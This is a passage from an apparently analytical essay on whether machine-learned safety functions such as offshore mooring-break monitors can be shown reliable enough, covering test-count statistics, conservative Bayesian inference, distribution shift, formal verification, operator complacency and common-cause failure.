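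Many offshore safety functions have very rare demands, as in the earlier example of one every ten years. Testers then have to establish only the PFD, because the low demand rate further reduces the frequency of dangerous failures. At a tenth of a second each, 2,995 test demands would take five minutes, and the 46,050 needed for a PFD of 0.0001 at 99 per cent confidence would take 77 minutes. For these functions, finding enough realistic demands is a much bigger problem than computing time.

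Simple shutdown logic fits the exception best, because it has few inputs and engineers know the right answer for each one, so they don't need machine learning to build it.

Testing a mooring monitor is also feasible if engineers trust the simulator. Kang and colleagues' system needs two hours of vessel motion for each analysis, so 2,995 trials would take about 250 days in real time, but a simulator could run them much faster. The result would apply only to breaks that behave like the simulated ones, and there is still too little field evidence to show that real breaks do.

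Early kick detection is harder to test in this way. Even if all 15 of the well control incidents that Havtil counted in Norway in 2025 were usable as trials, collecting 2,995 trials at that rate would take about 200 years. A company could stage inflows in a test well. If each took two hours, the tests would again last about 250 days without a break, and the company would still have to vary the rock, the drilling fluid and the crew's activities as widely as they vary in real wells. A learned gas detector would need staged releases in different winds and around different equipment. These test programmes would be large but not impossible.

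Equipment that controls a process continuously doesn't fit the exception. The weakest safety level for continuous operation allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Ladkin and Littlewood say that showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years. The strictest level would take 34,000 years. Managed pressure drilling would face this kind of requirement if it had a safety function.

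Engineers have run a test large enough for 99 per cent confidence in a PFD of 0.0001, which requires about 46,000 failure-free demands. Littlewood reports that they ran it on a protection system at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, whose software has about 100,000 lines of code. But he says the intensive testing behind the system's safety case did not statistically represent real demands, so it could not support a direct reliability claim. Experts combined it with other evidence and agreed on a PFD of 0.001, ten times weaker than the original requirement. The station's owners could use the system because a review of the wider safety case showed that 0.001 was low enough.

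Premise 3 is therefore too strong. Testing can support a PFD of 0.01, and with more effort 0.001, for a rarely needed function whose demands engineers can reproduce faithfully. It cannot support the failure rates expected of aircraft systems, or either PFD where nobody knows what realistic demands look like. For a mooring monitor, the dispute is mostly about whether the simulator reproduces real demands faithfully.

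### Adding evidence from before the test

The calculations so far leave out anything the engineers knew beforehand. Littlewood describes a result that he and Lorenzo Strigini published in 1993. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, an observer with only that record to go on can claim just a 50:50 chance that it will run for another t₀ hours without failing.

The result follows if the observer starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. A system with failure rate λ has a chance e^(−λt₀) of surviving the first t₀ hours, so a clean record makes high rates less plausible. Averaged over all rates, weighted by how plausible each now is, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. A 99 per cent chance of ten more years without failure would require a clean record of 990 years.

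An observer with good reasons to expect a low failure rate can rely on less testing. The usual Bayesian method is to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before the test and then update these probabilities, called the prior, with the results. But engineers rarely know enough to specify the whole prior, and when a test has no failures, the details they make up can determine the result.

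Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The engineers state only how confident they are, θ, that the failure rate is no higher than some design goal, ε. Many priors agree with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. If the system then passes n trials without failure, the engineers' confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p (where p is above ε) is at least

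θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. American drivers in 2013 had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. The ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is at least that safe. If the engineers are already 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, they need only 69 million. If they are only 10 per cent confident, they need 476 million, more than the ordinary calculation requires.

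The study also covers vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, where the requirement is much milder. With a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and 90 per cent prior confidence, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to claim no more than one failure in 1,000 miles. The same arithmetic applies to demands on a safety function. A PFD of 0.001 requires about 830 failure-free demands with 90 per cent prior confidence and 5,710 with 10 per cent, compared with 2,995 in the ordinary calculation. Engineers need fewer tests than in the ordinary calculation only if their prior confidence is above about 56 per cent.

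Engineers who start from this statement cannot claim a failure rate lower than the goal ε, however many tests the system passes. A failure can also greatly increase the amount of testing required. To support a claim of about four fatal events per billion miles after one fatality, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 3.88 billion miles even with the strong prior, while a Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion.

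The most serious difficulty is justifying the 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety systems that back up the car's learned software and that engineers can check by conventional methods. A mooring monitor that works alone has no such backup. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) try to get evidence from the learned component itself by combining its operational profile with measurements of how often small changes to an input alter the answer. They tested the approach on simulated underwater vehicles, among other systems, but described testing of learned components against an operational profile as still at an early stage.

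### The same limit applies to ordinary software

The trial-count formula doesn't depend on machine learning. Butler and Finelli were writing about hand-written programs. If an engineer accepts conventional shutdown software without 2,995 representative test demands, it seems unfair to reject a learned monitor for lacking them.

Ladkin and Littlewood support this objection. They find it odd that IEC 61508 does not require anyone to show that software meets its share of a reliability target, and they knew of very few cases in which anyone had shown this adequately.

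Some learned systems may even be easier to test than conventional ones. A mooring monitor that converts two hours of motion into a score, and keeps nothing from one analysis to the next, comes close to the simple program that the formula assumes. An operating system doesn't fit that assumption, because it carries information forward from the moment it starts. Everything between start-up and shutdown counts as a single input, and the same sequence will almost certainly never occur again. The formula therefore can't be applied directly to the records of a client that Ladkin and Littlewood discuss, even though about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system look like more than enough for SIL 3.

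This objection defeats the argument that a shortage of tests is by itself enough reason to refuse learned systems. But conventional software may have other evidence in its favour that learned systems lack. Zhao and colleagues (2020) write that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance, which makes evidence from operation more important. If they are right, the same shortage of tests weakens the case for a learned system more than the case for conventional software. The argument for refusal then depends heavily on Premise 4.

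### Whether rapid progress changes the answer

Another objection is that AI is improving so quickly that today's failure rates will soon be out of date. General-purpose models can now do long tasks that earlier ones could not, and perhaps monitoring systems will improve in the same way.

The usual measures of this progress concern much higher failure rates than are acceptable for a safety function. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports the length of task a model can complete with 50 per cent or 80 per cent success. A safety function that succeeded 80 per cent of the time would have a PFD of 0.2, which is too high even for SIL 1 and 200 times the 0.001 needed in the example. METR's tasks have little in common with detecting a broken mooring line, so its results do not show that a specialised monitor fails that often, but they also give no reason to think that one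 meets a PFD of 0.001.

Zhao's 2026 paper explains why benchmark scores alone cannot establish reliability in use. Many benchmarks consist of tasks chosen for their difficulty, to reveal weaknesses, and their mix of tasks may be nothing like a particular user's. In one study he cites, a language model scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on how much of each kind of reading a user was assumed to do. In another, changing only the format of a question changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

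The objection is stronger as a prediction. If a detector's failure rate started at 0.2 and halved every year, it would reach 0.001 in less than eight years. Nobody can rule that out, so an engineer who says learned systems will never be good enough is guessing. But each tenfold improvement takes ten times as many trials to confirm, so progress gets harder to measure as the systems get better.

Frequent updates make testing harder. If a vendor releases a new version every three months and a full set of staged trials takes 250 days, each version will be obsolete before its trials are over. The operator can keep one version and test it properly, but then it misses the improvements in later ones.

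## Why the other grounds for trust are weaker for learned systems

Engineers rarely run thousands of representative demands on shutdown software before they trust it. They rely mostly on a written specification, code that a reviewer can compare with it, physical theory that holds beyond the tested cases, and a design that stays the same after approval. Premise 4 of the argument for refusal is that these grounds cannot support trust in a learned system either. All of them are weaker for learned systems, but by different amounts, and more of them remain for a small mooring monitor than for a large image-recognition network.

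### The specification

Engineers who build conventional safety software first write a specification of what it must do. They can then check separately whether the program meets the specification (verification) and whether meeting it would make the installation safe (validation). A specification for a simple shutdown function might require the valve to start closing within a second of the pressure passing 100 bar. That requirement covers every pressure, including those nobody has tested.

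Nobody knows how to write an equally simple rule for recognising a broken mooring line in two hours of vessel motion. In a learned component, training examples take the place of the rule, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Such a specification is always incomplete, because engineers cannot collect an example of every possible input. They have to assume that an input between two training examples should get an answer between the two known answers. This assumption can fail badly. The report shows a photograph of a school bus that an image-recognition network classified correctly. After researchers made tiny changes to many of its pixels, the network classified it as an ostrich, although the two pictures look identical to a person.

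An operator can still specify a learned monitor's overall task, for example by requiring it to report 99 per cent of broken lines within two hours, over a stated range of seas and cargoes. But the engineers don't have the smaller requirements that would connect this one to each part of the program.

As a partial substitute, the committee proposes that designers divide the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, then state how much training data each scenario needs and how that data must vary. For a mooring monitor, the catalogue might cover wave height, current, cargo and where the line breaks. Several teams can draw up their requirements independently. Close agreement between them is a good sign but not proof, since all the teams may forget the same condition.

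### Code and its reviewers

In conventional software, a reviewer can find the line of code that compares the pressure with the limit, trace it to the requirement, and notice if the programmer typed "less than" instead of "greater than". A neural network has no such line, and the National Academies committee considers it impossible to find errors or gaps in the training data by inspecting a large network's internals.

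Reviewers can still examine the training data, the training program and the ordinary code that delivers the sensor readings, and they can look for shortcuts. The committee describes a system for distinguishing bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A mooring monitor could learn a similar shortcut if its engineers simulated most of the broken lines with a full cargo and most of the intact ones with an empty hull. It might then detect cargo instead of broken lines, and still score well on a test with the same flaw. To find such a shortcut, engineers can change an input that should not matter and see whether the answer changes, or use explanation software that estimates which inputs influenced the result. Both methods work best on shortcuts that someone has thought to look for.

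Some learned models are simple enough to read, but they may be much less accurate. In *An application of machine learning to the motion response prediction*, Morris-Thomas and Martens (2025) compared seven models that predict how far waves, wind and current will push a moored vessel. The most readable was a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. Its typical error was 4.2 metres. The most accurate, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of many decision trees and had a typical error of 0.5 metres, about an eighth as large.

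Review is also less effective for large conventional programs than for a pressure trip. The developer who wrongly assured assessors that its software did not use GPS had access to all the code. So the most assurance from review is lost when a learned system replaces simple shutdown logic, and less is lost when it replaces a conventional program that no one fully understands.

### Physical theory and missing accidents

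Offshore companies have few records of severe accidents because their engineers work hard to prevent them. DNV's position paper *AI + Safety* (2018) starts from this scarcity. A learned model predicts well when the future resembles its training data, and it has the least data on the rare situations where a wrong answer does the most harm. DNV concluded that ordinary data-driven methods are unsuitable for decisions about such events.

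The paper illustrates the problem with golf. A professional tournament produces about 8,500 shots, not counting putts, and a program trained on them could give a player good advice about which club to use. Its advice would be useless on the moon. On Earth, the longest shots come from clubs that send the ball off at a low angle with little backspin, and the pitching wedge, which sends it up steeply, has the shortest range. The moon has almost no air, so spin makes no difference. The range there depends only on the launch speed v, the launch angle θ and gravity g:

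R = v² sin(2θ) / g.

On the moon, where there is no air, a golf ball travels farthest when launched at 45 degrees, so at similar swing speeds the wedge becomes the longest club. More tournament data would not reveal this reversal, but anyone who knows the equation for range can predict it without having seen a shot on the moon.

Engineers can do the same for moorings. The formula for the vessel's period predicts a slower swing after a line breaks, even for a design that has never lost a line. The former ExxonMobil engineer who wrote for MIRI contrasts the detailed causal models that safety engineers usually have with the benchmarks that frontier AI laboratories rely on. Mooring monitoring has little accident data but good physics, which puts it in a better position than frontier AI.

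Physics only helps if someone applies it to the right case, as another of DNV's examples shows. In 1997 a Swedish magazine found that the new Mercedes-Benz A-class could overturn in a sudden swerve at a fairly low speed. If a car's centre of mass is at height h and its wheels are a distance b to either side, it starts to tip in a turn of radius r when

v²/r > gb/h,

and starts to slide when v²/r > μg, where μ is the friction between tyres and road. If b/h is smaller than μ, it tips first. The calculation is short, but the company's engineers missed the problem, and DNV cites an estimate of about $175 million for the delay. Conventional engineers, too, overlook combinations of conditions, which counts against any version of premise 4 that treats their methods as dependable by nature.

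DNV's remedy is to combine learned models with causal and physical ones. Engineers use measurements to learn how conditions vary, then use a physical simulator to predict what would happen in accidents that nobody has recorded. A detailed simulation can take days, which is far too slow in an emergency, so they train a model to imitate the simulator and give an immediate answer. They run most of their simulations close to the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and during training they penalize dangerous errors more heavily than harmless ones.

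Designers of mooring monitors already follow part of this advice when they train on simulated breaks. But the monitor then depends on the simulator. If the simulated rope is stiffer than the real one, the monitor learns the wrong period, and a test on the same simulator cannot expose the mistake.

### A design that stays the same

A certificate for a shutdown valve is useful because the valve on the platform is the same as the one the inspector approved. DNV warned in 2023 that its conventional certificates, which normally last three to five years, could become invalid with every data point an AI system collects. That warning would apply to a system that keeps learning in service. The owner of a mooring monitor can freeze its parameters after training, so that the same record of motion always produces the same score.

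The vessel and its surroundings will still change. Morris-Thomas and Martens write that their model needs retraining if the facility's weight changes or the mooring lines touch the seabed in different places. The National Academies committee expects systems in varied environments to need a permanent routine of spotting new conditions, collecting data on them and retraining. The owner must therefore choose between a fixed model that goes out of date and an updated one that the earlier tests didn't cover. When programmers make a small change to conventional software, a reviewer can often work out which functions it affects, but retraining can alter every number in a network.

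DNV has since made this its main theme. In March, DNV (2026) announced that AI does not operate as a fixed, predictable component, so assuring it once is not enough, although proven methods from safety-critical industries are a robust starting point. *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, the position paper behind the announcement, calls for continuous assurance of the whole system, combined with the routines companies use to monitor and update learned models in service. The older concern about missing knowledge remains. In slides from last November, Hafver (2025), who contributed to the 2018 paper, still recommended an approach based on risk and uncertainty for gaps in knowledge.

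DNV, which sells assurance, evidently believes that companies can adapt existing methods to AI, and so it rejects the strongest form of premise 4. The continuous monitoring it proposes would show within weeks that a mooring monitor had begun to raise more false alarms, but it would take much longer to show a rising miss rate, because real breaks are rare.

### What the simulator leaves out

A good test result may not hold in use because of distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers used for training and testing and the data the system receives in use. The National Academies committee gives three causes: the training and testing data may not cover all the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, a simulator may differ from reality, and cases that were rare in training may become common. Rare cases are a problem because training normally reduces the average error,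 and an algorithm can achieve a low average while doing badly on them.

Even a small change in operating conditions can make a learned system perform much worse. The National Academies committee describes a learned controller for racing drones that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a slight change to the track, human champions easily outperformed it.

For a mooring monitor, assume a miss rate of 1 per cent in the conditions that the simulator covers. Assume also that 5 per cent of real breaks happen in conditions it left out, and that the monitor misses half of those. The overall miss rate is

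0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.0345,

or 3.45 per cent, more than three times the rate in the test. Out of 10,000 breaks, the monitor misses 345, and 250 of these happen in the conditions that nobody tested.

Further work inside the simulated conditions achieves little. Halving the miss rate there would reduce the overall rate only to about 3 per cent, and eliminating simulated misses altogether would still leave it at 2.5 per cent. Extending the simulator to half of the omitted breaks would help more. If the monitor performed as well on these as on the breaks already simulated, the overall rate would fall to about 2.2 per cent. A PFD of 0.001 would be much harder to reach, because the simulator could omit no more than one real break in 500, even if the monitor caught every break in the simulated conditions.

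The next table varies the two assumptions about the omitted breaks and keeps the simulated miss rate at 1 per cent.

| Share of real breaks left out | 10% of them missed | 50% missed | All missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09% | 1.49% | 1.99% |
| 5% | 1.45% | 3.45% | 5.95% |
| 10% | 1.90% | 5.90% | 10.90% |

Engineers cannot tell from the simulated test which of these results applies to their monitor, and they would learn it only slowly from experience at sea. Even if all 190 vessels in the world fleet used the monitor in the worked example, a miss in the omitted conditions would occur only about once in ten years.

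Simple shutdown logic can also meet conditions that its designers did not foresee, but they affect it less. A program that closes a valve at 100 bar does so whatever made the pressure rise. A working tension sensor on a mooring line shows a loss of tension after a break in almost any weather. The learned monitor has the advantage of not needing tension sensors, but it has to infer the break from its effect on the whole vessel, which depends on the sea, the cargo and the other lines.

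### A vessel-motion model in use

The model that Morris-Thomas and Martens developed is a good test of these worries because a version of it is already in use on an operating facility. It predicts how far a turret-moored vessel will move, and the tension in its mooring lines, for a given combination of waves, wind and current. It does not detect broken lines. The crew uses the predictions to help decide when to disconnect from the mooring before bad weather. If the model predicts too little tension, the crew may stay connected too long.

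Morris-Thomas and Martens kept a fifth of the data out of training and used it to measure the errors. The average errors for the most important quantities were below 5 per cent. The full data set represented 495 years of weather and included artificial tropical storms and a few reconstructed cyclones. Significant wave height, roughly the average height of the highest third of the waves, reached 8 metres for wind-driven waves and almost 9 metres for swell. Wind speeds reached 42 metres a second, which is hurricane force.

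The data therefore included severe seas, but it is impossible to tell how well the model handled them. In three quarters of the sea states, the wind-driven waves were no higher than 2.7 metres, so milder conditions dominate the averages, and Morris-Thomas and Martens do not report a separate error for the severe ones. They found no systematic bias in predictions of the vessel's movement up to 50 metres, which is somewhat reassuring.

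Their line tension results show why the average is a poor guide to safety. The table gives the errors in kilonewtons for five of the models.

| Model | Average error | Largest underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 197 | 3,974 |
| Single decision tree | 158 | 4,199 |
| Random forest | 39 | 1,428 |
| Neural network | 45 | 597 |
| XGBoost | 29 | 1,769 |

Morris-Thomas and Martens chose XGBoost, which had the lowest average error. Its largest underestimate of the tension was 1,769 kilonewtons, about the weight of 180 tonnes and 60 times its average error. The neural network was less accurate on average, but its largest underestimate was only a third as big. One extreme case in a test set of roughly 200,000 is weak evidence that the neural network is safer, but an engineer worried about breaking a line would want to know what sea conditions produced that error before choosing between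 the two models.

The 5 per cent figure measures agreement with a simulator. Morris-Thomas and Martens list comparison with measurements at sea as future work, although the system is already in service. Some test conditions may also be very similar to training conditions, because a statistical procedure generated part of the dataset by imitating the rest.

Two of their design decisions follow the spirit of DNV's advice. They calculate the vessel's heading from physics, because this was faster and more accurate than learning it. They also forbid the working system to extrapolate beyond its training data. This is sensible, but it means the model gives no prediction in a sea worse than any in that data, when the crew might want one most.

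### Five per cent and one in a billion

The National Academies committee notes that a 5 per cent error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while engineers can build critical subsystems with failure rates below one in a billion. It considers this gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

The first number is a share of images, while requirements as strict as the second usually apply to failures per hour. To compare them, an engineer would need to know how many images the system processes in an hour and how many wrong answers it takes to cause a failure. The 5 per cent figure is also out of date, since another chapter of the study puts the best ImageNet error below 3 per cent.

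The gap is much smaller for many offshore safety functions. If demands on a function are rare, a detector that misses 5 per cent of them has to become five times better to meet a PFD of 0.01, and 50 times better to meet a PFD of 0.001. Either improvement would be difficult, but the committee's comparison suggests a factor of 50 million.

The committee's explanation of the gap is more convincing than the numbers. It finds that current learned components fall short because their statistical assumptions discount rare events and cannot guarantee steady performance in all operating conditions. It adds that most of what engineers know about preventing faults in conventional software does not carry over to software without a specification, and that some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning. But it does not recommend a general refusal. It wants developers to redesign the components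 to maintain a verified accuracy throughout their operating conditions, and to build systems that act cautiously when a component's output is uncertain, as a car might slow down until its cameras can identify an object ahead.

### Repairs inside the model

Developers have four main ways to restore some of the lost grounds for trust. Each can establish something useful about a mooring monitor if certain assumptions hold.

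**Physical constraints.** DNV's 2018 paper describes models that cannot break a known rule, such as an upper limit on an output or a requirement that it rise whenever a certain input rises. If engineers build the rule into the model's structure, the output follows it for every input, including seas missing from the data, but they have to assume that the rule is true. The rule that a line's tension rises as the vessel moves away from the line's anchor is true only while the line is intact. After a break the tension disappears, so the rule is false in the one situation the monitor has to recognise. Sa'ad's comparison of measured motion with that of an intact vessel avoids this problem, but it depends on predicting intact motion correctly in every sea.

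**Stated uncertainty.** A model can output a confidence level with each answer. Its confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 99 per cent confidence are right 99 per cent of the time. Engineers can check this on a fairly small amount of data, but the National Academies committee stresses that the data must closely match the data the system will receive in use. Calibration is also an average. If a monitor outputs "intact" with 99 per cent confidence 10,000 times and is right 9,900 times, it is perfectly calibrated, even if all 100 errors occur on broken lines in calm seas.

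Some methods give higher uncertainty estimates as an input gets further from the training data. DNV demonstrates one, the Gaussian process, on a mathematical surface with 15 sample points. When the engineer chooses the points badly, the model matches all 15 and still gets the shape of the surface wrong, but its uncertainty is high in the gaps between them, which is a valuable warning. How much the uncertainty grows depends on how smooth the model assumes the surface to be, and the estimate can still be too low if the surface changes suddenly between two points.

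**Detection of unfamiliar inputs.** A second program can compare each new input with the training data and raise an alarm if it looks unfamiliar. In the worked example, suppose this program flags 80 per cent of the breaks that the monitor misses in omitted conditions. Misses without any warning then fall from 3.45 to 1.45 per cent of all breaks. If the program flags only 20 per cent, they fall to 2.95 per cent.

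Engineers can estimate the figure by leaving some known conditions out of the training data and counting how many the program flags later. They must assume that these conditions resemble the unforeseen ones it will meet in use, and the committee says nobody can test that assumption before deployment. Networks also tend to learn only the features they need for their task. If a new condition differs from the old ones in some other feature, the network may represent both the same way, and the detector will not flag the new one.

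**Formal verification** uses a program to prove that a network has some property for every input in a defined set. For example, a simple detector might multiply its inputs x by fixed weights w and add the results to get a score. If sensor noise changes the inputs by a total distance of at most ε, the score cannot change by more than |w|ε. With |w| = 2 and a score 0.6 above the alarm threshold, no disturbance smaller than 0.3 can silence the alarm. For a neural network, verification software can compute similar limits layer by layer.

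This is a real proof, which no amount of testing could provide. According to the National Academies committee, however, the available methods cover only narrow kinds of disturbance and do not scale to large networks. No one can state mathematically what it means for a picture to contain a car, either. A mooring monitor with a few motion sensors might be small enough to verify, so scale is less of a problem offshore than in self-driving cars. But a proof about small disturbances to the recorded breaks does not cover a break that moves the vessel very differently.

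### Systems that nobody can specify

In 2026 a dispute among AI safety researchers raised the question of whether the usual engineering methods can apply at all to a system with no specification. It began with Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had written in 2021 that people worried about human extinction from AI were making a serious mistake by rejecting safety practices from other fields. A year later he urged them to write a detailed specification of how AI should behave. Some specialists in critical systems also see value in the older methods. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) examines how experience with systems such as aircraft flight control could support AI safety frameworks.

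*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026) is a reply to Achiam by a physicist who once worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe to the sun. He writes that these engineers know what a device must do in every situation that matters and what environment it will face. They have a model that explains how the properties of the device's parts produce its performance. They compare the model's predictions with detailed measurements from many tests, because a mismatch can reveal something they have overlooked even when the device passes.

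Learned monitors lack most of this last safeguard. A test shows whether the monitor gave the right answer, but engineers seldom have a theory that predicts what score the network should give each case. Without one, they can't tell from the test whether the monitor reached a correct answer for the wrong reason.

Byrnes was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can. He argues that nobody could specify in advance what such a system should do while running an innovative company, because much of its value would come from ideas nobody has had yet. He still regards the engineering practices as the bare minimum for anything that must work the first time. He concludes that researchers need to find a way to apply these practices to an AI's motives and are nowhere near doing so.

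One commenter replied that engineers could start with narrower tasks and make a model succeed at them 99.99 per cent of the time. Byrnes compared this to a car that is 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but may fail completely at speed in cold rain. Another commenter pointed to safety engineer Nancy Leveson's methods, which focus on specifying the outcomes to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. Byrnes had answered a similar suggestion in his post, writing that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably obey even a rule such as "don't break the law".

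The commenters' suggestions work better for a mooring monitor than for AGI, because engineers know what the monitor should report and can list the outcomes they want to avoid. But Byrnes's point about the car still applies to the monitor.

An AI agent that supervises safety barriers, like the one favoured by the chief executive whom Lootz and colleagues cite, would be harder to justify. Each separate logic it would take over has a specification that a reviewer can check. If the agent also had to decide what to do when several barriers failed at once, engineers might be unable to specify the right response to every combination of failures, and they would then have no complete standard for testing or verifying it.

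## Whether people or independent safeguards can catch what the system misses

An engineer can accept that testing and inspection leave a learned system's failure rate uncertain and still want to install it, because no safe installation depends on a single component. Valves stick and detectors drift, so designers add other safeguards. With those safeguards, a monitor that misses one broken line in a hundred might be as acceptable as a valve that fails on one demand in a hundred.

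*Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts, recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component and building a safe system around it. One of its examples, borrowed from Leveson, is a pressurised tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion more violent. A relief valve releases gas before the pressure gets that high, so the tank can be safer even with thinner walls. For a learned model, equivalents of the valve include limits outside the model, an independent system to detect its mistakes, and people to oversee it.

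Premise 5 is that people and other safeguards do not reliably catch what the system misses. The evidence for this is much stronger for people than for well-chosen technical safeguards.

### An operator watching a monitor

Suppose a mooring monitor misses 1 per cent of breaks, and an operator independently catches nine in ten of the breaks it misses. The overall miss rate is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. This tenfold improvement is also the most that the standards recommend assuming for a barrier that a person must activate. But the calculation assumes that the operator stays as alert as before once the monitor is installed.

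Havtil has found that many companies rely on someone always being there to step in if the AI fails. Its principal engineer, Lootz, objects that people who monitor automated systems lose track of the situation and become less able to intervene effectively over time. They also trust automated decisions too much, and she believes many digitalisation projects neglect this.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) measured the effect in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* by giving 24 adults three tasks at once on a simple flight simulator. The participants steered a target with a joystick and kept fuel tanks at the right level while software monitored four gauges. A gauge developed a fault sixteen times in every ten minutes. If the software detected the fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. If the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on,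 and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. The participants knew that the software was imperfect and that they were responsible for catching its misses.

For some participants the software's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 of the 16 faults in every ten minutes or 9 of the 16. For the others it alternated between these two levels. The second group soon caught more than 80 per cent of the software's misses, while the first group's detection rate stayed low throughout the automated sessions. Both groups had done well when they watched the gauges without help, so the first group did not lack the skill. Within the first group, those whose software caught 14 faults did not differ significantly from those whose software caught 9. When the software stopped detecting faults altogether in the last 20 minutes, the first group improved but still did worse than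 the second.

In a companion experiment, the researchers automated one task at a time and asked participants to report any small deviations they noticed in the software's performance. Participants reported 50 per cent of these deviations when the software steered, 40 per cent when it monitored the gauges and 25 per cent when it managed the fuel. These are rough figures from groups of six people, who gave their reports only afterwards.

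If an operator who relies on the mooring monitor catches only three in ten of its misses, the overall miss rate is 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007, or 0.7 per cent. The table applies this calculation to a vessel with a 2 per cent yearly chance of a break. All the catch rates are assumptions.

| Monitor's misses that the operator catches | Overall miss rate | One undetected break in |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 0.1% | 50,000 years |
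| 3 in 10 | 0.7% | about 7,000 years |
| None | 1% | 5,000 years |

An operator who relies on the monitor adds very little to it, but the vessel may still be safer with the monitor than without it. An operator who caught nine breaks in ten without any monitor would miss 10 per cent of them, compared with 0.7 per cent for the operator and monitor together. The pair would do worse than the unaided operator only if the monitor missed more than 14 per cent of breaks. So over-reliance means the company can't claim a miss rate of 0.1 per cent, but it may still have a good reason to buy the monitor.

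### Why a missed failure is hard to notice

A false alarm gives the operator something to investigate. A missed failure leaves the screen showing "intact", exactly as it did the day before.

The participants in the simulator could see the gauges, but a mooring crew would have to notice a change in the vessel's motion. In the earlier example with ten lines, one break lengthened the period by about 5 per cent, so a swing of 100 seconds would take 105, a difference nobody will notice by eye. The crew has hours or weeks to find the break, compared with ten seconds in the simulator. It can send down an underwater vehicle, but it needs a reason to do so.

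A company could assign someone to do nothing but watch. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments and found that they caught faults very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the software was. When they also had other work, they began to rely on it too much after about 20 minutes. But a dedicated watcher may not stay alert for long. In the experiment in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed only once. Among people with a simple task, more noticed the failure if it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. The same was true of people doing several complex tasks, but not of those with a single complex one.

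All these sessions were short, and the software in the 1992 experiment missed at least two faults every ten minutes. A crew whose vessel loses a line once in 50 years would almost never see its monitor miss a lost line. The experiments cannot show what that crew would do, but such long periods without a miss seem unlikely to make people more watchful.

In 2018, an Uber test car failed to recognise a person with a bicycle and killed them. A safety driver was in the car to take over, but footage from inside showed gaps in the driver's ability to do so. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites the accident as evidence that people are generally ineffective as backups to automation, because they become complacent when not in active control. (AUC, the area under a curve, is a common score for classification software.) The paper also objects that companies use the person in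 the loop to absorb the blame.

Too many alarms create the opposite problem. *SafeLLM* (Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Teesside offshore wind farm has had up to 500 alarms in 24 hours, about one every three minutes. Crews cannot investigate every alarm at that rate. If the monitor missed only 1 per cent of mooring breaks but the crew wrongly dismissed one in twenty of its correct alarms, about 6 per cent of breaks would get no response.

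Designers can make human checks more dependable. Kroll and colleagues quote a 1915 principle that if an operator's act is essential to safety, the machine should make that act mechanically necessary. A mooring monitor could withhold its answer until the crew entered their own reading of the line tensions. The crew would then have to make the independent judgement that the calculation assumes.

The company could also stage failures. *Safety* suggests feeding wrong predictions into a working system so that its designers and users prepare for real ones. A mooring company might sometimes replace the live tension readings with those of a broken line, keep the monitor's display on "intact", and count how often the crew noticed. It could then replace the assumed catch rate of nine in ten with a measured one. There is little incident data to measure from at present. Havtil says nobody has reported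 an AI incident to it, and that the industry has no criteria for reporting one.

### Safeguards that fail together

Technical safeguards aren't prone to human lapses of attention, but they can fail together. Two detectors, each with a probability of failure on demand of 0.01, would both fail on one demand in 10,000 if their failures were independent. If a tenth of each detector's failures instead have a cause that disables both, such as a loss of power, that cause alone would disable both on one demand in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.1). This is ten times the independent rate, and making the detectors' separate faults rarer would hardly reduce it.

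Engineers call this common-cause failure, and Norwegian rules require barriers to be independent partly to prevent it. Giving each detector its own power supply, cables and enclosure does a lot to keep one physical fault from disabling both, but it doesn't help if their software contains the same mistake.

One solution, proposed in 1978, was N-version programming. Several teams write a program to the same specification without consulting each other, and the computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test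 cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

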